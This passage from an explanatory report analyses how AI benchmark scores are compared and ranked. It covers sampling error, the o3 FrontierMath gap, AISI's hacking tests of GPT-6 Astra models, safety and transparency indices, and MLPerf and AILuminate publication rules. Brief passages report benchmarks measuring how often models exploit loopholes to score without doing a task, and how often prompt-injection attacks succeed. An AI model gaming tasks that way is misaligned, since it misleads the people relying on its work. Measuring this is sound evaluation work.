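The standard errors may also be the wrong size for this comparison. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and Epoch's standard errors are roughly what one would expect from random variation in which questions were included. But Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so most of that variation should cancel out, and the test probably misses some real gaps. Epoch also treated each developer's score as if it had no random error, which could have the opposite effect of making chance differences look like real gaps. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would solve both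 problems, but would require developers to publish their models' individual answers.

GPQA Diamond is also an easy benchmark to reproduce. The questions are multiple-choice and a model can answer them without tools, so a developer's scaffold can have little effect on the score. Epoch warns that its finding may not hold for other benchmarks.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

Epoch runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI announced a score of just over 25% when it demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025, and two days later Epoch published its own result for the released model, which was about 10%. Crouse (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's o3* that the model had done worse than OpenAI originally stated.

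At least three things had changed between the two tests: the model, the computing budget and the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, found that the released o3 also did much worse on its tests than the December preview had, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as Candid.Technology reports. Epoch thought OpenAI might also have used a stronger scaffold. Epoch used 290 problems from a February 2025 version of the benchmark, while OpenAI may have used the 180 in the November 2024 version.

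If the newer set kept all 180 older problems, the change of questions explains at most about 9.5 of the 15 points. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Even if the December model had failed all 110 added problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Most of the remaining difference must come from the model, the computing budget or the scaffold. Separating those would require running both versions of o3 with both budgets on the same problems, and only OpenAI had the December version.

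The gap shows that the December figure was a poor guide to the product customers got in April. The figure could still be true, since a more powerful version with a large budget may well have scored 25%. The comparison with other models was the weaker part of the announcement. Chen mentioned the unusual settings, but a reader who saw 25% next to 2% couldn't tell how the other models would have done with a similar budget.

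Epoch also had a financial tie to OpenAI, which had paid for the development of FrontierMath. Epoch wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this, which it received only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the benchmark's contributors hadn't known about the sponsorship, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them. It also hadn't explained at first what the agreement said about OpenAI's access to the problems. These facts are a better reason to doubt OpenAI's 25% than Epoch's 10%, because Epoch's result was unwelcome to its sponsor.

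Even finding the developer's figure can be difficult. On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) saved copies of the launch page as its scores changed. One of the scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the early afternoon, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.99% on the live page. OpenAI said it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. It added that the ARC Prize Foundation had independently measured 99.9%, though only with a particularly powerful setup. The foundation's result supports OpenAI's number, but not a comparison with scores from the standard harness.

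### How often anyone else runs the test

These cases are unusual because two parties published a score for the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how rare that is, using a collection that combines the EveryEvalEver database with information about models and benchmarks. In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

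Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the database's 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and that party was often not the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test, 383 of 401 models had only third-party results, six had only the developer's, and 12 had both. The developer was most often the only source for agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps and scaffolds matter most. This was true in 15.1% of cases, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

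The researchers also checked whether each result included the settings needed to repeat it. For most benchmarks, they looked only for the temperature and the maximum output length. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings they looked for. In 180 cases where a developer and a third party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the third parties' entries included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' included 0.0%.

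To see whether results agreed, the researchers flagged any group in which the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Of the 181 groups with scores from more than one organization, they flagged 94, or 51.9%. They also found a flagged difference in 7.2% of all multi-party pairings. That percentage is out of about 900 pairings, and in most of them the parties seem not to have reported the same metric in a comparable form. The 51.9% is the better estimate of how often scores diverge when they can be compared, although it rests on only 181 groups.

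The flag marks groups with a wide spread of scores, regardless of who reported the higher ones, so the 94 flagged groups are not a count of exaggerations. Some of the widest spreads are between outsiders. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, three organizations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9%, and neither the lowest nor the highest is attributed to OpenAI. For Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the database may have merged results for different models under one name.

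A single threshold for every benchmark also does not account for sampling error, as the researchers acknowledge. If two people each run the earlier example model, whose true score is 55%, once on a 30-problem test with identical settings, their scores will differ by more than five points about 58% of the time. On a 500-problem test, that will happen only 2% or 3% of the time. Some of the 94 flags could therefore be due to chance, while a real four-point difference on a large benchmark would go unflagged.

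The data are also uneven. They come from volunteers and automated tools, and English-language benchmarks and leading models are overrepresented. A setting counts as missing if it isn't in the database, even if the developer stated it in a long system card. The average for developers is exactly 0.0%, which suggests that the collectors may have missed some settings. The researchers also list GPT-5's FrontierMath score as reported only by OpenAI, although Epoch runs that benchmark and publishes its own results. The audit is good evidence that readers can't easily find the settings behind a score, but weaker evidence of what developers have disclosed.

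### One tester, several developers

A single tester can give every model the same questions, software and scoring rule, so differences in method don't affect comparisons within that test. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this by running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards to keep those safeguards from interfering with the tests.

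The results showed no clear winner. On factual questions without web access, for example, OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Whether that favors Claude depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. Both companies had designed their tests while working on their own models, so a rival's model might do better because nobody had trained it against that test, or worse because the prompts did not suit it. The exercise was a valuable check on each developer's blind spots, but neither company presented it as a ranking.

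Government institutes have tested models jointly through an international network founded in November 2024. In the first exercise, institutes from several countries tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This couldn't produce a ranking of models, but differences in the results could show differences between the testers. A later exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents and risks such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the purpose of that exercise was to improve the methods for such tests.

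Two of the institutes have gone further and compared developers. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts several models' scores on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The chart includes 95% confidence intervals, so readers can see which differences might be chance. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. This amounts to a ranking, but it is preliminary and covers only one type of ability.

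AISI has also expressed such comparisons in months. In mid-2026 it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Measuring the lag in months avoids the need to explain what a five-point difference means. AISI cautioned that the result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in closed ones.

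Scores from one tester can still be hard to compare over time. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on its expert-level hacking tasks. Some weeks later it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%. Yet AISI's newer chart showed GPT-5.5 in the lead, according to The Decoder, so Mythos Preview's score in the newer data must have been lower than the 73% first reported. The original gap was also small. The full suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, and if about a quarter are at expert level, 1.6 points is less than half a task.

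AISI's settings have changed as well. On its easier tasks, it averaged ten runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five for later ones, and set a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). On the harder tasks, the limit was 50 million. In a separate study, AISI found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

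### The UK institute's December 2026 test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test. The test network, Zero Energy, imitates that of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted way in. The model had to obtain the research section's administrator password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

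AISI stated an unusual number of conditions, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists:

- OpenAI's safeguards were off.
- No security team, human or AI, was responding to the attack.
- One of Windows' main protections for passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
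- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put out of their reach at the start.

These conditions weaken some conclusions much more than others. Because of the router mistake, the test can't show that either Astra model would have broken in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. But if Sol faced the same network with the same mistake, the conditions don't explain why it failed every time while the newer models never failed, so the comparison is strong evidence of progress between OpenAI's models.

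The success rates can't separate the two Astra models. A true success rate as low as 78% is still plausible at the 95% confidence level after 12 successes in 12 runs, and one as low as 76% after 11 in 11. But GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The results also don't rank OpenAI against other companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says only that the institute expects to test other laboratories' leading models. Until it does, the lack of a Claude or Gemini score is not evidence of how those models would perform. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI also regards its results as a minimum, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might improve them. A rival's later score would be fully comparable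 only if AISI kept the same network, but it plans to correct the router and add a second starting position.

AISI's test checked OpenAI's conclusion without repeating any of its scores. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* notes. AISI's results are consistent with that rating. For a danger rating, a different test that supports the same conclusion may be more useful than a rerun of the developer's own, because a rerun would repeat any flaw in the original. But AISI needed OpenAI's help, because it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, which most outside testers could not have obtained.

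Developers rarely explain publicly what they did about an outsider's findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. Of 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. The researchers counted a fix only if the company publicly linked it to the finding, so companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly. When an outside result conflicts with a system card, readers therefore often won't learn whether the developer disputes it.

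### What outside testers should disclose

An outside score depends on its setup as much as a developer's does, so testers need to describe their methods too. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, asks every evaluator to disclose at least five things:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to
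- the method, including the data, the scoring and any checks by people
- the version of the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer

Disclosure of conflicts of interest would have covered Epoch's contract with OpenAI. The list resembles what STREAM recommends to developers for chemical and biological tests, but it applies to any evaluation. ISED advises testers to withhold dangerous material, attack methods that would help criminals, and a large part of any test set that could leak into training data. Testers can share some of this with governments or the developer instead.

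ISED illustrates uncertainty with two models that score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions. The 95% interval for the lower score runs from 74% to 89%, which includes the higher score. Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a significant difference, because a question-by-question comparison can be more sensitive. Here, even if the higher-scoring model got everything right that the other did, plus four more, the difference would not be significant. If the models were equally good, four disagreements would all go the same way one time in eight.

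The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* gives more detailed advice to third-party testers. (The network is the same group of government institutes under a new name.) It says that testers should always score different models' outputs by the same criteria and with the same graders. Depending on the purpose of the test, they may hold prompts and settings constant or adjust them to get the best from each model. The guidance leaves open the old question of what a fair setup is, but it recommends that testers record their choice, along with the model's version, the company serving it, the prompts, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on.

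Testers who adjust their prompts should do so on one part of the questions and report results from another, typically 20% to 30% of them. This prevents them from fitting the prompts to the test, but it makes results from a small benchmark less precise. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and a model that gets 85% of them right has a standard error of about five points, roughly twice Epoch's. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, test safeguards or test how models tend to behave, so it is little help with many of the safety results that are hardest to compare.

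The network recommends that testers check early results against developer-reported scores and investigate large discrepancies, because a company that serves a model may run it in a degraded form without the tester noticing. This is sensible, since a low score often comes from a faulty setup. But a tester who looks for errors only when the scores disagree will correct mistakes that lower the score and may overlook ones that bring it close to the developer's figure. Some of the resulting agreement therefore comes from the checking itself. Testers could let readers judge how much by publishing both their first and final results, with a list of what they changed in between.

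## From scores to rankings

Ranking one model or company above another, often "overall", is a larger claim than reporting their scores. Even when the results are comparable, the gaps between scores have to be larger than chance would produce. If the ranking combines several results, its publisher needs a reason for how much each one counts. The publisher also has to treat companies fairly when some of their results are missing.

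### When a gap is too small to set an order

Suppose two models take a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and score 85% and 88%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the scores as proportions and n is the number of questions. That gives √[(0.1275 + 0.1056)/198], or about 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the three-point gap runs from about −3.7 to +9.7, so the test does not establish which model is better. With scores in this range, the gap would have to reach about 6.7 points, or the test would need about 1,000 questions.

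Even if five models were equally good, each with a true score of 85%, their highest and lowest scores on this test would differ by about six points on average, and a leaderboard would rank them from first to fifth.

When both models answer the same questions, a paired test is sharper, because both tend to miss the hard ones. It ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong and compares them on the rest. Scores of 85% and 88% correspond to 168 and 174 right answers. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 46 questions, split roughly 26 to 20, which could easily be chance. If they differed on only six questions and the second model got all six right, the result would be significant by the usual convention, because equally good models would produce a split that uneven only one time in 32. If they differed on ten questions, split eight to two, the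 result would not be significant, because equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. All three cases produce the same two percentages, so a reader needs the question-by-question results to tell them apart.

Without those results, it is often safer to rank models in groups than to give each its own place. Epoch AI's own GPQA runs support only three groups among the eight listed models. The standard errors are too large to separate Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The next four models, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Llama 4 Maverick, also form a group, and Mistral Large is clearly last. Some publishers avoid exact places by giving broad grades, as the safety benchmark AILuminate does, or give no grades, as Evaluation Cards does.

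### How weights decide who leads

Suppose company A scores 80 on one test and 50 on another, while company B scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, B leads by 67.5 to 65. If the first test counts for 60%, A leads by 68 to 66. For any weight w on the first test, the totals are

A = 80w + 50(1 − w)

B = 60w + 75(1 − w)

The two are equal when w is 5/9, or about 56%. Both rankings are arithmetically correct. The right weight depends on what the ranking is for, so the scores alone can't determine it.

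Equal weights also need a justification, because they depend on how the publisher divides up the subject. If the publisher splits the first test into two halves, and each company scores the same on both halves, the simple average becomes 70 for A and 65 for B, which puts A in the lead without any new information.

If one company scores at least as well as another on every test and better on at least one, it can't rank lower, however the tests are weighted. Readers can check a published ranking for such pairs and, for the other pairs, calculate how much the weights would have to change to reverse the order.

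### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

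On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. The other three, xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33), received failing grades.

The index ranks companies on a mixture of safety, policy and openness. Its indicators include models' scores on safety benchmarks, companies' rules for protecting whistleblowers and whether companies publish the standing instructions they give their models. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that opposes such a ban therefore loses credit, even if it tests its models carefully.

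The top three places hardly depend on the weights, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. The order is less stable lower down. On the published letter grades, Alibaba would overtake Meta if current harms counted for about 40% of the total instead of a sixth. Z.ai finishes 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, although Alibaba's letter grade is equal or higher in all six domains. This can happen because each letter covers a range of numerical scores. In a domain with four reviewers, a one-step change in one reviewer's grade would be enough to reverse their order. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed.

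The index has no fixed rule for scoring missing information. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The second approach treats missing evidence as mildly good evidence. Answering the institute's survey is also an indicator in the index. Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, which might explain the 0.01 difference between their scores.

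Mistral objected that the index penalizes open-source efforts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and says customers can therefore build in the controls they need. The objection has some merit for the indicator on whether a company prevents further training from removing its safeguards, because this is hard to do once anyone can download the model. It doesn't explain Mistral's failing grades for governance and safety frameworks, since a company can write a framework whether or not it publishes weights. Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish weights, and both scored higher.

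Axios also notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panelists share its concerns. A panel with other views might have given existential safety less weight. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says the index is already influencing discussions inside companies. Five of the nine companies answered the latest survey.

*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that the panel criticized first-placed Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran that killed about 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the company's system had been used. The panel still gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company for current harms, a B−. Averaging also lets good grades for openness offset poor ones elsewhere.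 If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six would fail.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ranks companies on openness alone. It lists 100 items of information, such as the size of the training data, the energy used in training and the results of risk evaluations, and gives a company one point for each item it discloses in enough detail. IBM came first with 95 points, followed by the business-software company Writer with 72 and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

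Giving every item one point is also a choice of weights. Twelve items concern how a company acquired its training data, and only four concern the model's capabilities. Google is two points ahead of Amazon, but if the 15 main topics counted equally, Amazon would lead by 42% to 40%. Two researchers scored every item separately and at first disagreed on ten or eleven items per company, so a two-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

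The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding down). The two scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 items were new, 36 were revised and only nine were unchanged. The set of companies also changed, with low scorers such as xAI joining. Nine companies appear in both editions, and for the eight whose changes Wan and colleagues state, the average fall was just under six points. Stricter items may explain part of that fall too. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) led with the drop but included advice to interpret it with care. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. For example, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing and energy its training used.

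An item that a company doesn't disclose normally scores zero. The researchers make an exception if the company says it lacks the information and names who has it. They also generally award the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company clearly says so.

Not taking part in the index at all has a different effect. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and left the remaining ten without a score. The companies' own reports averaged 54 points, and the researchers' reports averaged 25. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in openness. On six items that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points, and the six that didn't averaged 3.5. But a company writing its own report can also disclose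 facts that no outsider could have found. Companies could also respond to their first scores with corrections and further disclosures, and scores rose by an average of almost ten points. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much work a company did for the index.

Companies gave several reasons for not taking part. One did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The third reason is unconvincing because the top three companies all sell mainly to businesses.

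Google, which took part, gave more specific reasons for leaving items blank. It argued that exact computing figures could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. IBM and Writer disclosed all the computing items, but the developers thought to use the most computing disclosed the least. They may have more to protect. The index gives no credit for having a good reason to withhold information, so a low score can reflect justified secrecy as well as evasion.

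### The study of twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues rank twelve companies' written frameworks for managing severe risks, all published after the Seoul summit. They adapted their 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

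Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework for each criterion would score only 51%.

The scores reflect what companies promise in their published frameworks, not whether they keep those promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company then released Grok 4 without a model card. The study notes this but still scores the framework as written. A company with careful internal practices would lose points if its framework described them in little detail.

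First place depends on how the areas are weighted. Anthropic leads on treatment and governance, and OpenAI leads on identification and analysis. OpenAI would come first if identification and analysis together counted for 57% of the score instead of 50%. Other rankings reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which placed fourth and fifth. AI Lab Watch, which covers safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C−, although it drew on indicators from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the twelve-framework study. The companies had updated their frameworks by then, so the reversal may reflect changes to the documents as well as different graders.

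SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they favored G42. But their results age quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026. The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticized the new version for weakening Anthropic's commitment to pause development.

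A framework that doesn't address a criterion scores zero on it, but a company with no published framework is left out of the ranking. Six companies that had promised a framework at Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not published one. The ranking therefore places Cohere last for its weak framework and omits Mistral.

### Do these rankings punish candor?

Cohere's position supports the common objection that, in rankings based on disclosures, a company may do better by publishing nothing than by publishing something bad. The same problem arises with the training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five summaries, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, so they received no grade.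 The article criticizes them more severely than Microsoft, but a reader who saw only the grades would find Microsoft at the bottom.

The AI Safety Index gives mixed evidence on whether disclosure helps a company's grades. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. The disclosure was unflattering because the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute recommended that OpenAI, and no other company, evaluate such risks earlier. OpenAI still came first for risk assessment, and reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave. In the frameworks domain, publishing a framework made little difference to the grade. xAI received a D for a framework with serious gaps, and Z.ai and Alibaba received a D− with no framework at all.

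The scoring rule determines whether a company gains by withholding a low score. Suppose two companies each score 60 on three safety tests and 30 on a fourth, but only one publishes the 30. On that fourth test, the published results average 55, and the lowest is 20.

| How the ranking treats the missing result | Company that publishes | Company that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out of the average | 52.5 | 60 |
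| Fills in the average published result | 52.5 | 58.75 |
| Fills in the lowest published result | 52.5 | 50 |
| Counts it as zero | 52.5 | 45 |
| Runs the test itself | 52.5 | 52.5 |

If r is the company's result, s the value that the ranking gives to silence and d any bonus for publishing, then publishing pays when

r + d > s

Filling in missing results with the average of the published ones can cause unraveling in reverse, where nearly every company withdraws its result. Suppose four companies have results of 20, 40, 60 and 80, with an average of 50. The two lowest gain by withdrawing theirs. The average of the remaining results is then 70, so the company with 60 withdraws too, and only the best result stays public. Filling in the lowest published result has a similar flaw, because the company with 20 can withdraw and receive 40. The value given to a missing result has to be fixed in advance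 and be no higher than the worst possible result.

A zero can be unfair to a company that could not run the test, so the transparency index's exception for missing information is useful. The publisher of the ranking must also specify the test, or companies will avoid the zero by publishing results from an easy one. And the rule works only if the ranking includes every company that meets a fixed standard, such as having a model above a certain level of ability. Otherwise companies that publish no results drop out, as they did from the frameworks study.

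The transparency index reverses the incentive by awarding a point for publishing a result, whatever it is. IBM listed scores of 0.81 to 0.87 on a test of harmful answers, and it would have earned the same point with much worse ones. A company already in the index can't lower its score by being candid. But the score doesn't measure how safe the company's models are, so a publisher that wants to rank companies on both disclosure and test results would do better to report the two separately than to add them together.

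Another solution is for the publisher to test the models itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the testing company Gray Swan has launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Google could not have improved its place on this benchmark by keeping its own results private. On prompt injection, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

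An overall ranking would still need to weight the benchmarks, since OpenAI leads on one of these and Google on the other. Outside testers also can't measure a company's whistleblower protections or the models it uses only internally. A ranking that covers those subjects has to rely largely on what companies disclose, so its rule for scoring companies that don't disclose matters most there.

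## Rules that limit comparison, ranking and publication

A use restriction is a rule that limits how people may publish, compare, rank or advertise an evaluation result. Even an accurate ranking of fairly tested models can break one. Laws against misleading advertising already cover false statements, so use restrictions matter most when they block true statements.

| Who imposes the rule | Whom it binds | What it usually forbids | Legal lever | Usual penalty |
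|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a benchmark | Anyone who uses the benchmark's name | Comparisons with unlike tests; unlabeled or unofficial results | Trademark | Demand for a correction, public notice, exclusion from official results |
| Organizer of a joint evaluation | Organizations that take part | Advertising; comparisons with named rivals | Condition of entry | Exclusion from later rounds |
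| Company that sells the product | Its customers | Running benchmarks, or publishing the results | Contract | Loss of the account, a lawsuit |

Who can safely ignore a rule depends on how it is enforced. A trademark owner can act against someone with whom it has no agreement, but only over the use of the name. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a newspaper that repeats a score that a customer agreed not to publish usually breaches nothing. The threat of exclusion has little effect on a team that doesn't plan to return.

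### MLPerf

The industry association MLCommons owns MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer hardware trains and runs AI models. MLCommons members and approved test partners can submit results for review, and MLCommons verifies those that pass. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let everyone else publish results if they put the word "unverified" next to each score and add a note that MLCommons has not verified it. Outsiders can't submit results for review, so their scores carry this label however carefully they ran the tests.

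The conditions on comparison are stricter. MLPerf results "may not be compared against non-MLPerf results", and two MLPerf results must come from the same benchmark and scenario, in versions that MLCommons lists as compatible. (A scenario is the pattern in which requests reach the system, such as one large batch or a stream from many users.)

A company may compare compatible results from very different machines, such as its own 8-chip system and a rival's 16-chip system, if it states both chip counts. It must also state any difference in version, division, or whether the hardware is on sale. Companies in the Closed division all run the same model by the same rules, while those in the Open division may change the model. A company that compares results across divisions must explain why the Open result would not have qualified as Closed.

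Under these rules, an outside company could report that its 8-chip system completed an MLPerf training test in an unverified time of 20 minutes, compared with a verified 25 minutes for a rival's 16-chip system, if it added the required footnotes. MLCommons forbids the company from claiming that its 20 minutes beat the 30 minutes another rival had measured with a private test, even if that test used the same model and data and the comparison might be fair.

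MLCommons also allows companies that submit results to calculate performance per watt only from system power measured by MLPerf's method, not from a chip's power rating. In one of its examples, a system with a 250-watt chip processes 1,000 frames per second and draws 500 watts in total. Another, with a 150-watt version of the chip, processes 900 frames per second and draws 400 watts. By measured power, the second system is 12.5% more efficient, with 2.25 frames per second per watt against 2.0. By the chips' ratings, it would appear 50% more efficient, with 6.0 against 4.0, because the ratings exclude the power used by the rest of the machine.

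MLPerf's rules permit rankings. Anyone may combine several scores into a single figure if they cite each score, explain the method and don't present it as official. Companies that submitted results can't publish them until the official publication date, and everyone else must wait another two weeks. This prevents outsiders from publishing competing results during the first days of news coverage.

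Anyone can report a violation. Violators must take the material down within three business days of being notified by MLCommons. MLCommons can also demand a correction, issue a public statement about the violation, refuse the company's future submissions, or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. Its main legal basis for enforcement is its trademark in the MLPerf name. American trademark law generally lets people use a name truthfully to refer to the thing it names, so MLCommons might lose a lawsuit over an accurate comparison. For a chip company that wants verified results, losing the right to submit them is probably a greater threat than a lawsuit.

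### AILuminate

MLCommons has much stricter rules for AILuminate, its benchmark of how often chat models give harmful answers. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. For each language, it has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test.

Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, publishing unofficial results is "strictly prohibited". The ban covers results from the online practice test, even though it uses the same private grading system as the official test. A developer may discuss practice results internally if it labels them as unofficial, but it can't put them in a system card, even with that label. The guidelines list no penalties, though MLCommons invites people to report violations.

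MLCommons also restricts how developers may use official AILuminate results. A developer may link to MLCommons' website or state a model's overall grade, along with the language, the version and the date it looked up the result. It may compare that grade only with official grades from the same version and language, and it may not compare AILuminate results with those of any other benchmark. MLCommons lets people combine several AILuminate results into one figure, but this permission doesn't cover an index that averages AILuminate with other safety tests.

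The guidelines do not define "comparison". A system card could probably list an AILuminate grade in one row and another benchmark's score in the next, but it could not call one result better than the other.

A writer may therefore state, with the required footnote, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet received "Very Good" and GPT-4o "Good" on version 1.0 of the official English benchmark. Both grades appear in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. A developer may not write that its new model got "Very Good" in its own run of the practice test, even if this is true. The MLPerf rules would allow the equivalent statement with only a label and a footnote.

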